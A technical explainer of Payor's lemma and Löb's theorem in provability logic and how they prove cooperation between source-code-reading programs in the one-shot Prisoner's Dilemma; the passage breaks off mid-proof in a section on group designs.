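# Payor's lemma and cooperation between programs that reason about each other by proof

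## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code, and the role of Löb's theorem

Payor's lemma is a result in modal logic, the branch of logic that studies operators such as "necessarily" and "provably". James Payor found it, and the mathematician Andrew Critch published it in February 2023. The lemma gives a short proof that programs which read each other's source code will cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Earlier proofs relied on Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about what a mathematical theory can prove about its own proofs.

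### The Prisoner's Dilemma with readable source code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. The table shows one possible set of payoffs, with Row's payoff before Column's. Only how each player's payoffs rank matters.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

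If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row therefore does better by defecting whatever Column does, and the same holds for Column, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 2. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains is an outcome from which neither player can gain by changing its own move alone. When people play the game repeatedly, they can punish a defection in a later round, but they can't do this in the one-shot game.

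This reasoning assumes that neither player's move can depend on the other's. Tennenholtz (2004) dropped that assumption in *Program Equilibrium*. Two players each submit a program to a computer, which runs both. Because a program is also text, each program can read the other before it picks a move. Tennenholtz defines a program equilibrium as a choice of programs, one per player, such that no player could get a higher expected payoff by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. This is a Nash equilibrium in which players choose programs instead of moves.

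Suppose both authors submit the program "cooperate if the other program's text is identical to mine, otherwise defect". The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each author gets 2. If one author switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining copy defects and the author who switched gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, and it produces cooperation in a one-shot game.

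Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved, for games in general, that program equilibria can produce any combination of payoffs that some choice of strategies yields, provided each player gets at least as much as the others could hold that player to. Program equilibrium therefore shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that players will reach it.

Howard and McAfee both described the copy-matching program in the 1980s. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only within a clique of exact copies. It reacts to how the opponent's code is written and ignores what the code does, so one extra space in the file is enough to turn cooperation into defection. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*,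 note that Howard wrote CliqueBot in BASIC and McAfee wrote it as a formula of recursion theory, so the two versions would have defected against each other. Critch (2016) calls the test for equality "a fragile condition". A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would then have to foresee every suitable partner.

A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a fix studied by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in which each program sometimes acts without simulating, so the chain of simulations eventually stops. Payor's lemma is used in another approach, in which a program looks for a proof of what its opponent will do.

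### What PA proves, and what it can express about proofs

The programs look for their proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Numbers can encode a program's text and every step of its run, so "Program A cooperates with program B" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel showed that numbers can also encode proofs, so PA has sentences about its own proofs.

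Two symbols keep apart things that are easy to confuse:

- ⊢x means that PA proves x. This is a statement about PA, made from outside it.
- □x is a sentence inside PA. It means "some number encodes a PA proof of x", or, more briefly, "x is provable".

□x is an ordinary sentence, so it can be part of a longer one. For example, PA might prove □x→y ("if x is provable, then y") without proving x or y. The programs below depend on sentences of this kind.

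Löb set out three conditions on □, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists:

- **Necessitation:** if ⊢x, then ⊢□x. Whenever PA proves x, it also proves that x is provable.
- **Distributivity:** ⊢□(x→y)→(□x→□y). PA proves that if "x implies y" is provable and x is provable, then y is provable.
- **Internal necessitation:** ⊢□x→□□x. PA proves that if x is provable, then it is provable that x is provable.

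Necessitation requires a proof of x. It does not justify x→□x, "if x is true, then x is provable", which is false for some sentences because, as Gödel showed, PA cannot prove every truth of arithmetic. Internal necessitation is an implication, but its premise is □x, not x. Necessitation and distributivity together give another rule, monotonicity: if ⊢x→y, then ⊢□x→□y.

The list does not include the implication □x→x, "if x is provable, then x". Anyone who believes that PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, must accept every sentence of this form as true. Their truth does not settle whether PA itself can prove them, and cooperation between proof-searching programs depends on whether it can.

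### FairBot and the apparent regress

FairBot is the program that cooperates exactly when it finds a PA proof that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects. For any opponent X, its definition amounts to

FairBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with FairBot).

The definition can mention FairBot itself because standard techniques allow a program to refer to its own source code. This idealized FairBot can search proofs of any length, but a program that has to finish needs a limit on the search.

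Suppose two FairBots meet, perhaps written by different people in different languages. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". A holds only if the first program finds a proof of B, and B holds only if the second finds a proof of A, so there seems to be no place for a proof to begin. Barasz and colleagues remark that mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with the definition. Löb's theorem shows which of them happens.

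### Löb's theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem states that if ⊢□x→x, then ⊢x. In other words, PA proves "if x is provable, then x" only when it proves x. The philosopher Graham Priest explains in Inference (2021) why this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, every sentence □x→x is true, yet PA can prove only the ones for which it can also prove x. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where x is a contradiction. Then □x→x amounts to "PA is consistent", which PA can prove only if it is inconsistent.

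The proof needs a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if L is provable, then x". Gödel's diagonal lemma guarantees that one exists for any x. L is a fixed point, a sentence provably equivalent to a formula that mentions that same sentence. It is also auxiliary: it occurs neither in the theorem's assumption nor in its conclusion. Assume ⊢□x→x. Then:

1. ⊢L↔(□L→x), by the diagonal lemma. **The auxiliary fixed point enters here.**
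2. ⊢□L→□(□L→x), by monotonicity, from the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. ⊢□L→(□□L→□x), from line 2 by distributivity.
4. ⊢□L→□□L. **This is internal necessitation.**
5. ⊢□L→□x, from lines 3 and 4.
6. ⊢□L→x, from line 5 and the assumption □x→x.
7. ⊢L, from line 6 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
8. ⊢□L, from line 7 by necessitation.
9. ⊢x, from lines 6 and 8.

Internal necessitation is needed because deriving □x from line 3 requires both □L and □□L, and line 4 derives □□L from □L. The key step is from line 6 to line 7. Line 6 is exactly the condition that L expresses, so once PA has proved line 6, it has proved L.

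Löb's proof has the same structure as Curry's paradox, as Priest's essay in Inference points out. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then Julius Caesar was a frog". Similar steps, with "true" in place of "provable", appear to prove that Caesar was a frog. The paradox relies on the principle that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes. Löb's proof cannot use the corresponding principle for provability, so it has to assume □x→x for the particular x in question. A pair of FairBots satisfies that assumption.

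### Why two FairBots cooperate

Vladimir Slepnev first proved that FairBots cooperate with each other, in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues reproduce the proof. PA can verify from the two source codes that each program cooperates if it is provable that the other does:

1. ⊢□A→B and ⊢□B→A, from the definition of FairBot.
2. ⊢(□A∧□B)→(A∧B), from line 1.
3. ⊢□(A∧B)→(□A∧□B), because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part.
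4. ⊢□(A∧B)→(A∧B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢A∧B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem, with x as the sentence A∧B.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot finds the part of the proof that concerns its opponent, and cooperates. The proof needs only the implication in line 4, so it avoids the apparent regress in which each program waits for the other.

Mutual defection is ruled out because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. If the rule is reversed, so that a program defects exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent defects, the same five lines, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that two such programs defect against each other. Löb's theorem therefore leads to whichever outcome the programs' rule makes conditional on a proof, whether that outcome is good or bad.

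FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and if PA is sound, X does cooperate. If PA proved a false sentence about what X does, FairBot could cooperate with a defector and receive 0. Levine assumes something narrower than soundness, that PA proves only true facts about the outputs of the programs involved.

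Two FairBots are therefore in program equilibrium. A program facing FairBot earns 2 if FairBot cooperates, because the program must then be cooperating too, and at most 1 if FairBot defects. A second FairBot earns 2, so no other program can do better.

FairBots can cooperate despite differences in source code that would make CliqueBot defect. For example, a FairBot written in BASIC cooperates with one specified in recursion theory. The two can even search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that those systems share a suitable common core. The set-up requires a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and perhaps intractably long computations, so LaVictoire and colleagues present the theorems as showing that such cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

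### Payor's objection

The dissatisfaction with Löb's proof is that a reader can check all nine lines and still find it hard to say why two FairBots cooperate. For two FairBots, L is the sentence "if L is provable, then both programs cooperate". This sentence appears in neither program's code and has nothing to do with the payoffs or with either program's grounds for cooperating. Few would dispute the mathematics, and Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalized this kind of proof-based game theory in the proof checker Lean.

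Payor made a related objection in the discussion under Critch's post of February 2023. Payor argued that an agent should reason correctly about how its own action affects its opponent, see that mutual cooperation is available, and choose it for that reason, and that Löb's theorem is a poor model of such a choice. FairBot's rule supports this objection, because the program checks whether its opponent cooperates but does not check what the opponent would do if FairBot cooperated.

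*Comparing Payor and Löb*, a November 2025 post, also raises a practical objection, that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is very sensitive to the strength of the proof systems involved. The difference between PA and PA+1 (PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent) can be enough to make it fail, even though someone confident in one system would normally be confident in the other. FairBot tolerates that difference, so the objection does not apply to every program of this type, but it does apply to PrudentBot. This more cautious program, also designed by Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only if it can prove in addition that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy when it searches for this additional proof in PA+1, but not when it searches in PA.

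In a comment under a March 2023 follow-up post, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, Payor wrote that the hope behind the work was to find a method that would generalize to cases Löb's theorem does not cover.

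## The lemma, its proof, and what it shares with Löb's theorem

### Statement and authorship

Payor's lemma is a rule about what PA proves. For any sentence x:

If ⊢□(□x→x)→x, then ⊢x.

Löb's theorem has the same conclusion, but its premise is ⊢□x→x. The formula in Payor's premise, □(□x→x)→x, means that if the implication in Löb's premise is provable, then x is true.

PA proves the formula □(□x→x)→x for some sentences x and not for others. If x is a contradiction, such as 0=1, then □x→x amounts to "PA is consistent", and the whole formula amounts to "PA does not prove its own consistency". If PA is consistent, this is true by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but PA cannot prove it, because by Payor's lemma PA would then also prove 0=1.

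Critch published the lemma on 5 February 2023 in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* and credited Payor with it. The post's main theorem, inspired by Scott Garrabrant's ideas, applies the lemma to a group of three agents. The lemma originally assumed the equivalence ⊢□(□x→x)↔x. Critch dropped the right-to-left direction after seeing that the proof doesn't use it, which leaves less to check before applying the lemma. A second post, published on 2 March 2023, explains the proof in everyday language. Its title carries Payor's name, but the list of posts in LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* names Critch as the author.

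### The six-line proof

In Critch's everyday version, x is the sentence "everyone in the group cooperates", and □x means that the group verifies, by logic alone, that it will cooperate. Critch calls □x→x "trustworthiness", which means that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, then it does. A group can fail this condition, since a verifier can have bugs and people can misunderstand the group they belong to. The lemma's premise describes a group that will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy.

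| Line | Formula | Reason | Critch's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊢x→(□x→x) | Tautology | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. |
| 2 | ⊢□x→□(□x→x) | Line 1, by monotonicity | If the group verifies that it will cooperate, it verifies that it is trustworthy. |
| 3 | ⊢□(□x→x)→x | Assumption | If the group verifies that it is trustworthy, it cooperates. |
| 4 | ⊢□x→x | Lines 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy. |
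| 5 | ⊢□(□x→x) | Line 4, by necessitation | The group verifies that it is trustworthy. |
| 6 | ⊢x | Lines 3 and 5 | The group cooperates. |

Line 1 is true whatever x means, because an implication holds whenever its second half does. Line 2 puts both sides of line 1 inside a box. The proof then uses the assumption twice. The first use, combined with line 2, shows that the group is trustworthy, which we had not assumed. PA has now proved this, so by necessitation PA also proves that it is provable. This is what the assumption requires, so the second use gives x.

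"Trustworthiness" here means less than it does in ordinary speech, because □x→x uses the implication of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first half is false. A group that never verifies anything about itself therefore counts as trustworthy. Like Löb's theorem, the lemma also holds when x is "everyone defects". One commenter on the November 2025 comparison of Payor and Löb proposed calling □x→x "hope for x". The commenter argued that bringing about a bad x because one believes it will happen is harmful fatalism, which nobody would call reliable.

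### A proof with possible worlds

A commenter under Critch's post gave another proof, which uses possible-worlds models, also called Kripke models. Such a model has a set of worlds and specifies which worlds are visible from which. Each sentence is true or false at each world, and □x is true at a world exactly when x is true at every world visible from there. A world need not be visible from itself, so □x can be true at a world where x is false.

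Suppose that □(□x→x)→x is true at every world, but that x is false at some world u. Then:

1. □(□x→x) is false at u, since otherwise x would be true there.
2. So □x→x is false at some world v that is visible from u. This means that □x is true at v and x is false at v.
3. Since x is false at v, the reasoning of steps 1 and 2 applies to v as well, and x is false at some world w that is visible from v.
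4. But □x is true at v, so x is true at every world visible from v, including w. This is a contradiction.

So x is true at every world. The commenter started from Critch's original equivalence, but these steps require only the implication. They also work for any pattern of visibility between worlds, and by a standard completeness theorem, anything that follows in all such models can be proved from necessitation and distributivity.

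Payor described the idea behind the lemma in similar terms. An agent looks at what its opponent is thinking, but assumes that whenever the opponent checks whether the agent cooperates, the answer is yes. In the possible-worlds proof, v represents the opponent's thinking, and □x is true at v, which stops the regress after one more step.

Suppose Löb's premise, □x→x, is true at every world and x is false at some world u. Then □x is false at u, so x is false at some world v visible from u. For the same reason, x is false at some world visible from v, and so on without end, but no contradiction follows. To get one, a prover must either use the auxiliary sentence L and internal necessitation, as Löb's proof does, or rule out endless chains of worlds, as the standard models of provability logic do.

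In March 2026 a LessWrong contributor used this method to compare the two kinds of cooperation. The contributor assumed that one of two programs defects, wrote down what must then be true at visible worlds, and looked for a contradiction. For two programs based on Payor's lemma, the contradiction appeared two worlds deep. For two FairBots it appeared four worlds deep, and only after the contributor had added L by hand. The contributor considers a depth of two more natural because it corresponds to "I imagine you imagining me", which is about as far as people go when they think through such problems. Four is the depth of this particular proof, and nobody has shown that it is the minimum, so the need to add L is the clearer difference.

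### The rules that the lemma needs

Only lines 2 and 5 of the six-line proof depend on the properties of □. Critch cites necessitation and distributivity for line 2, and line 5 uses necessitation alone. A modal logic with both principles is called normal, and the weakest normal modal logic, K, has no other axioms or rules for □. The lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, as Kumar (2023) points out in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*.

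Abram Demski, who also wrote the November 2025 comparison, had already shown in his March 2023 post *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* that even distributivity is a stronger assumption than the proof needs. Distributivity applies to any implication a→b that is provable or believed, including one that appears only as a hypothesis in the middle of an argument, whereas monotonicity applies only to implications the system has proved. Monotonicity is enough here because line 1 is a tautology, so the system has proved it. Demski considers this an important weakening of the assumptions because degrees of belief can obey monotonicity without obeying distributivity.

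Critch writes that the lemma uses the same rules for □ as Löb's theorem. However, the standard proof of Löb's theorem, which Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* also sets out, needs internal necessitation and the auxiliary fixed point L, and Payor's proof uses neither.

Payor's proof still uses self-reference, but only what the programs already contain, whereas Löb's proof adds an auxiliary sentence, L. Critch explains that Payor's proof can do without such a sentence because x itself has the structure of a fixed point. One can think of □(□x→x) as the definition of x as a program, and Critch suggests writing the arrows from right to left so that they look like assignments to a variable. When the lemma is applied to real programs, their source code has to supply this structure.

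### Why the lemma is weaker than Löb's theorem

Lines 2 to 4 of the proof derive Löb's premise, ⊢□x→x, from Payor's premise. Applying Löb's theorem at line 4 would give ⊢x immediately, so the lemma follows from Löb's theorem. The lemma's premise is at least as strong as Löb's and its conclusion is the same, which is why it can be proved from fewer principles.

The reverse does not hold. To see why, let □x mean "x is known". Only truths can be known, so the logic of knowledge normally includes □x→x for every x. Adding Löb's rule to this logic would make every sentence provable, including contradictions. Payor's rule lets the logic prove nothing new. Since □x→x is a theorem for every x, so is □(□x→x), by necessitation. A proof of □(□x→x)→x therefore already yields x by ordinary logic.

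An even simpler reading takes □x to mean just x. Necessitation, distributivity and internal necessitation then hold trivially, and so does □x→x, but not every x is a theorem. The three conditions on □ are therefore not enough for Löb's theorem, which also needs the fixed point L. Under this reading L would have to be equivalent to L→x, which is impossible if x is false. If L were false, L→x would be true, and so L would be true. If L were true, x would be true as well. This is Curry's paradox again, which PA avoids because provability is not the same as truth.

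Before Payor's lemma, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) posed as an open problem whether Löb's theorem has a proof without L. The paper conjectures that it does, and that the way to find one is to construct an entire proof that refers to itself. Payor's lemma does not answer the question, because it proves x from a different premise. Reading □x as x shows that any such proof of Löb's theorem must use some fact about PA beyond the three conditions, and a proof that refers to itself would do so.

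### Where the two results coincide

Demski points out that □x and □(□x→x) are equivalent for provability in PA, which removes the difference between the two results. Line 2 of Payor's proof gives one direction, □x→□(□x→x). The other direction, □(□x→x)→□x, is Löb's theorem stated as a sentence of PA, and PA proves it.

If □x and □(□x→x) are equivalent, then □x→x and □(□x→x)→x are equivalent too. PA therefore proves Löb's premise for a sentence exactly when it proves Payor's premise for that sentence. So as long as programs search for PA proofs with no limit on length, the lemma cannot establish cooperation in any case where Löb's theorem fails to. It can still offer a simpler proof and a premise that may be easier to recognize in a program's code.

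Demski calls □x "belief" and □(□x→x) "trust", meaning belief that one's belief in x would be accurate. Löb's theorem implies that PA can trust itself about x only if it already believes x. This is a peculiarity of provability. A person can be confident that their opinion about tomorrow's weather is accurate without being confident that it will rain. The equivalence of trust and belief depends on Löb's theorem, so it isn't guaranteed for other kinds of belief, where one of the two results can hold without the other.

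### Löb's theorem by Payor's method

Near the end of *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, Payor concedes that "the core mechanism really does echo Löb's theorem", and shows this by using the method to prove Löb's theorem.

The derivation introduces a sentence X, which Payor calls a loop-cutter. X is equivalent to □(X→x), so it is true exactly when it is provable that X would lead to x. Assume Löb's premise, ⊢□x→x. Then:

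1. ⊢X→□(X→x), from the definition of X.
2. ⊢X→(□X→□x), from line 1 by distributivity.
3. ⊢X→□X. By line 1, X implies □(X→x). Internal necessitation turns this into □□(X→x), and since □(X→x) is equivalent to X, monotonicity gives □X.
4. ⊢X→□x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢X→x, from line 4 and the assumption □x→x.
6. ⊢□(X→x), from line 5 by necessitation.
7. ⊢X, from line 6 and the definition of X.
8. ⊢x, from lines 5 and 7.

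The last three lines follow the same pattern as the end of the proof of Payor's lemma. They establish an implication, which is therefore provable, and its provability is the condition required. A loop-cutter with an additional box, equivalent to □(□X→x), also works and looks more like the lemma, but it makes the proof slightly longer.

To get Löb's theorem, however, the method needs everything that the lemma did without: an auxiliary fixed point X, full distributivity in line 2, and internal necessitation in line 3. Löb's own sentence L provides such an X. L is equivalent to □L→x, so by monotonicity □L is equivalent to □(□L→x), which is the definition of X with □L in place of X. Critch's post *Löb's Lemma* proves, without assuming □x→x, that □L is equivalent to □x. In PA, then, X is equivalent to "x is provable".

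After finding the derivation, Payor wrote that the explanation of why the constructions might go further than Löb's theorem had failed. In a later, more hopeful edit to the post, Payor judges the constructions better founded than an approach based on Löb's theorem, but admits having no good explanation of why. The difference in required rules explains at least part of it, since the lemma holds in logics where Löb's theorem fails.

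### The length of the proofs

Critch claims that the lemma makes the proof of group cooperation about three times shorter, at roughly 6 lines of logic instead of 18. The 18 lines include a proof of Löb's theorem from scratch. The 6 lines cover only the lemma's proof, and using the lemma to prove Critch's theorem about groups takes three more.

Other ways of counting give a smaller gap. Löb's theorem has a nine-line proof at about the same level of detail as Payor's six lines. In *Löb's Lemma*, Critch proves Löb's theorem "in just 6 lines", but those lines rely on one direction of the equivalence between □L and □x, which takes four more lines to prove. By these counts, Payor's proof is about a third shorter than a proof of Löb's theorem.

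The saving in proof length matters more for a program that must find a complete proof within a fixed number of steps, because every line counts toward the limit. A mathematician can cite Löb's theorem in one line, as the proof that two FairBots cooperate does.

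## Agents that cooperate by the lemma

To use the lemma, a programmer has to write programs whose code lets PA prove the lemma's premise, □(□x→x)→x. Critch wrote such programs for groups, and Payor wrote them for pairs. Their rules look alike but protect the programs from exploitation in different ways.

### Critch's theorem for three agents

Let A, B and C be the sentences "agent A cooperates", "agent B cooperates" and "agent C cooperates", and let E be A∧B∧C, "everyone cooperates". The agents may search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as each system extends PA. Let □_A x mean that agent A's system proves x, and likewise for B and C, and let □_E x mean that all three systems prove x.

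Each agent looks for a proof of □_E E→E, which is Critch's "trustworthiness" applied to this group: if all three systems prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone does. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, an agent cooperates if its own system proves this sentence:

1. ⊢□_A(□_E E→E)→A
2. ⊢□_B(□_E E→E)→B
3. ⊢□_C(□_E E→E)→C
4. ⊢□_E(□_E E→E)→E, from lines 1 to 3. If all three systems prove □_E E→E, then all three agents cooperate.
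5. ⊢E, from line 4 by Payor's lemma, with E as x and □_E as □.

Line 5 requires □_E to obey the rules that the lemma needs, and it does. All three systems extend PA, so they prove everything PA proves. If all three prove both x→y and x, then all three prove y. □_E need not describe a single formal system, but Critch shows how to build one when each agent's system is PA plus finitely many axioms. The combined system is PA plus one axiom, which states that all of A's extra axioms hold, or all of B's do, or all of C's do.

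The theorem only gives conditions under which the agents cooperate. An agent that cooperates unconditionally also satisfies line 1, so the theorem alone does not protect an agent from exploitation. To be protected, an agent must cooperate *only* if it finds the proof.

### Two Payor-style FairBots

For two players, Payor first considered a program that cooperates if it can prove A→B, "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The difficulty is that an opponent such as FairBot responds to a proof that A cooperates, and not to the cooperation itself. If A might cooperate for reasons that its opponent cannot prove, A→B might not be provable. Payor therefore replaced A with □A. The result is the Payor-style FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it proves "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates":

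A↔□(□A→B).

Suppose its opponent follows the same rule, so that B↔□(□B→A). Then:

1. ⊢A→(□B→A), a tautology.
2. ⊢□A→□(□B→A), from line 1 by monotonicity.
3. ⊢□A→B, from line 2 and the definition of B.
4. ⊢□(□A→B), from line 3 by necessitation.
5. ⊢A, from line 4 and the definition of A.

Swapping A and B throughout gives ⊢B, so both programs cooperate. The proof uses the same two rules as the lemma. If the programs are exact copies, A and B are the same sentence, and the definition becomes A↔□(□A→A), the form in which Critch first stated the lemma's premise. An ordinary FairBot facing its copy gives A↔□A instead, a sentence equivalent to its own provability. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the March 2026 post that compared the two kinds of cooperation, points out that it took Löb's work to show that such sentences are provable.

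A 2026 post, *inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, puts the five lines into words by defining betrayal as defecting against someone even though there is a proof that they cooperate. A Payor-style FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent won't betray it. If you are such a player and have a proof that your opponent cooperates, you can prove that they won't betray you, since betrayal involves defecting, and so you cooperate. You therefore never betray anyone. Your opponent can prove this from your code, and so cooperates with you.

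### Matches against other programs

The table shows how the program fares against four opponents, assuming that PA is consistent.

| Opponent | What □A→B amounts to | Outcome | Does PA prove A's move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payor-style FairBot | Line 3 of the proof above | Both cooperate | Yes |
| Ordinary FairBot, B↔□A | Half of the opponent's definition | Both cooperate | Yes |
| Unconditional cooperator | True, because B is true | Both cooperate | Yes |
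| Unconditional defector | ¬□A, because B is false | Both defect | No |

The match with an ordinary FairBot has an even shorter proof than the match between two Payor-style FairBots. PA proves □A→B directly from the opponent's code, so necessitation gives □(□A→B), and A follows. Payor called this pair of rules the cleanest two-agent construction he knew.

The program earns 2 against the unconditional cooperator when it could have earned 3. The arrow in □A→B doesn't require B to depend on A, so the program treats an opponent that would cooperate anyway the same as one that is responding to it.

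Against the unconditional defector, the definition becomes A↔□¬□A, so the program cooperates exactly when PA proves that PA does not prove A. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof that PA fails to prove some sentence would also prove that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA has no such proof, so the program defects. PA can't prove that the program defects, because this is equivalent to PA not proving ¬□A, and proving that would again prove PA's consistency. PA+1 can prove it.

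This gap undid a proposal made in the discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*. The post's author wanted a "prudent" program in the spirit of Payor's rule, one that would cooperate with FairBots but take advantage of unconditional cooperators. Let P be "the prudent program cooperates" and Q be "its opponent cooperates". The program was to cooperate if PA proved two things:

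- □P→Q: if the program provably cooperates, its opponent cooperates.
- □¬P→¬Q: if the program provably defects, its opponent defects.

Against a FairBot, Q is equivalent to □P, so PA proves □P→Q. The other requirement becomes □¬P→¬□P, which means that PA does not prove both that the program defects and that it cooperates. This is again the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove, so the prudent program defects against the opponent it was meant to cooperate with. A similar calculation shows that it also defects against a copy of itself.

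The author found the problem only after working through the match with a program that always defects, and judged it fatal to the proposal. Assuming from outside that PA is consistent doesn't help, because the program must find its proof inside PA. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids the problem by doing part of its proof search in PA+1. Payor saw the difficulty as a fault in how provability logic represents such agents, and still expects a cleaner version of the prudent program to exist.

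### The program follows FairBot's rule

Payor also proved that no opponent can exploit the Payor-style FairBot. The proof starts from A↔□(□A→B) and assumes nothing about the opponent:

1. ⊢A→□A. A is equivalent to □(□A→B). Internal necessitation turns this into □□(□A→B), and monotonicity turns that into □A.
2. ⊢A→□□A, from line 1 by internal necessitation.
3. ⊢A→(□□A→□B), from the definition of A by distributivity.
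4. ⊢A→□B, from lines 2 and 3.

So whenever the program cooperates, PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and if PA is sound, the opponent does cooperate. But PA can't always prove the more direct statement A→B. Against an unconditional defector, A→B amounts to "the program defects", which PA cannot prove. *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) therefore distinguishes being unexploitable from being provably unexploitable.

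The converse of line 4 takes one step to prove. B implies □A→B, so by monotonicity □B implies □(□A→B), which is equivalent to A. Together the two directions give A↔□B, which is FairBot's rule. The Payor-style FairBot therefore plays exactly as FairBot does against any opponent that responds only to what is provable about the players' moves. CliqueBot, which compares source code character by character, could still tell them apart. The March post introduced the program as a new kind of FairBot, but its author announced in July 2026 that it was just the original one.

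This derivation uses internal necessitation but not Löb's theorem. *inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* states that proving the two definitions of fairness equivalent requires Löb's theorem. This is correct, because equivalence also requires showing that any program obeying FairBot's rule obeys Payor's, and that direction needs the theorem. It fails if we again read □x as just x, as in a possible-worlds model with a single world that sees only itself. Two FairBots can both defect there, since A↔□B then requires only that A and B match. Payor's rule becomes A↔(A→B), which is false when A is false, so two programs that obey it must both cooperate.

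*Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether every program that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself is equivalent to FairBot, if its rule concerns only the current match. A commenter answered that this is true of rules without nested boxes but false in general. The counterexample cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates, A↔□□B. It cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem, and it is unexploitable by two applications of soundness. It is not equivalent to FairBot, since PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this program. PrudentBot defects because even PA+1 can't prove that the program defects against an unconditional defector. Payor's rule also has nested boxes, but it reduces to FairBot's.

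### Exploitation in groups

Critch writes that the group theorem allows unexploitable agents "without Löb's Theorem". This is true of the proof of cooperation, but the protection against defectors still relies on Löb's theorem.

Suppose that all three agents search in PA, so that □_E is just □, and that A cooperates only if PA proves □E→E. If A cooperates, then ⊢□E→E, so ⊢E by Löb's theorem, and if PA is sound, B and C cooperate too. Payor's argument for pairs does not work here. It derives □B from □(□A→B) using the fact that A's cooperation is itself provable. The same step would derive □E from □(□E→E) only if □E were provable, which requires everyone's cooperation.

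The single world that sees only itself confirms that some principle like Löb's is necessary. This check is an addition to Critch's argument, not a part of it. Let A and C follow Critch's rule and let B always defect:

1. B is false, so E is false.
2. □E is true exactly when E is, so □E is false as well.
3. □E→E is therefore true, and so is □(□E→E).
4. A and C cooperate, as their rule requires, and B exploits them.

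In this world, □ satisfies Löb's three conditions, but Löb's theorem fails, so the conditions alone cannot protect A. In PA, Löb's theorem rules out this case.

### Cooperating because no argument exists

Step 3 of that check depends on an implication being true because its first half is false. A commenter under Critch's post warned that an agent that proved there was no argument for everyone's cooperation would have proved □E→E, and so would cooperate. Another commenter called this a "selfless and self-destructive" property and asked why any agent would adopt it.

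Payor replied that the agent can never find such a proof. □E refers to proofs of any length, and PA would have to prove its own consistency to prove that none exists. PA can rule out proofs of E only up to a given length. Payor conceded that the construction may work "just because two different weirdnesses are canceling each other out". He still trusted the underlying idea, which is to cooperate if choosing to do so leads to a good outcome, and thought it deserved better mathematics.

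The reply is sound when everyone searches in PA, but it can fail when agents use different systems, which Critch's theorem also allows. Suppose A searches in PA+1, B always defects, and A's code lists PA as B's system. PA proves that B defects, so PA could prove E only if PA were inconsistent. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so it proves that PA does not prove E. Since □_E E requires a proof in every system, PA+1 also proves that □_E E is false. A therefore proves □_E E→E and cooperates with a defector. An agent can avoid this by cooperating only if all three systems prove □_E E→E. The theorem's proof still works with that stricter condition, and Löb's theorem, applied to □_E, again protects the agent.

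### Payor's designs for groups

In March 2023 Payor described two other ways to build a cooperating group. In one, all members check for themselves what would happen if they provably cooperated:

- A cooperates if □(□A→B∧C).
- B cooperates if □(□B→A∧C).
- C cooperates if □(□C→A∧B).

Payor's proof removes one member at a time. With the steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. ⊢(□A∧□C)→B. If A and C are both provable, then so is □B→A∧C, which is what B needs.
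2. ⊢□C→(□A→B), which is line 1 rearranged.
3. ⊢□C→□(□A→B), from line 2 by monotonicity and internal necessitation.
4. ⊢□C→A. Line 3 and □C together give □(□A→B∧C), which is what A needs.
5. ⊢□C→B, by the same reasoning with A and B exchanged.
6. ⊢C. Lines 4 and 5 give □C→A∧B, which is therefore provable, and this is what C needs.
7. ⊢A∧B, from lines 4, 5 and 6, since ⊢C gives ⊢□C.

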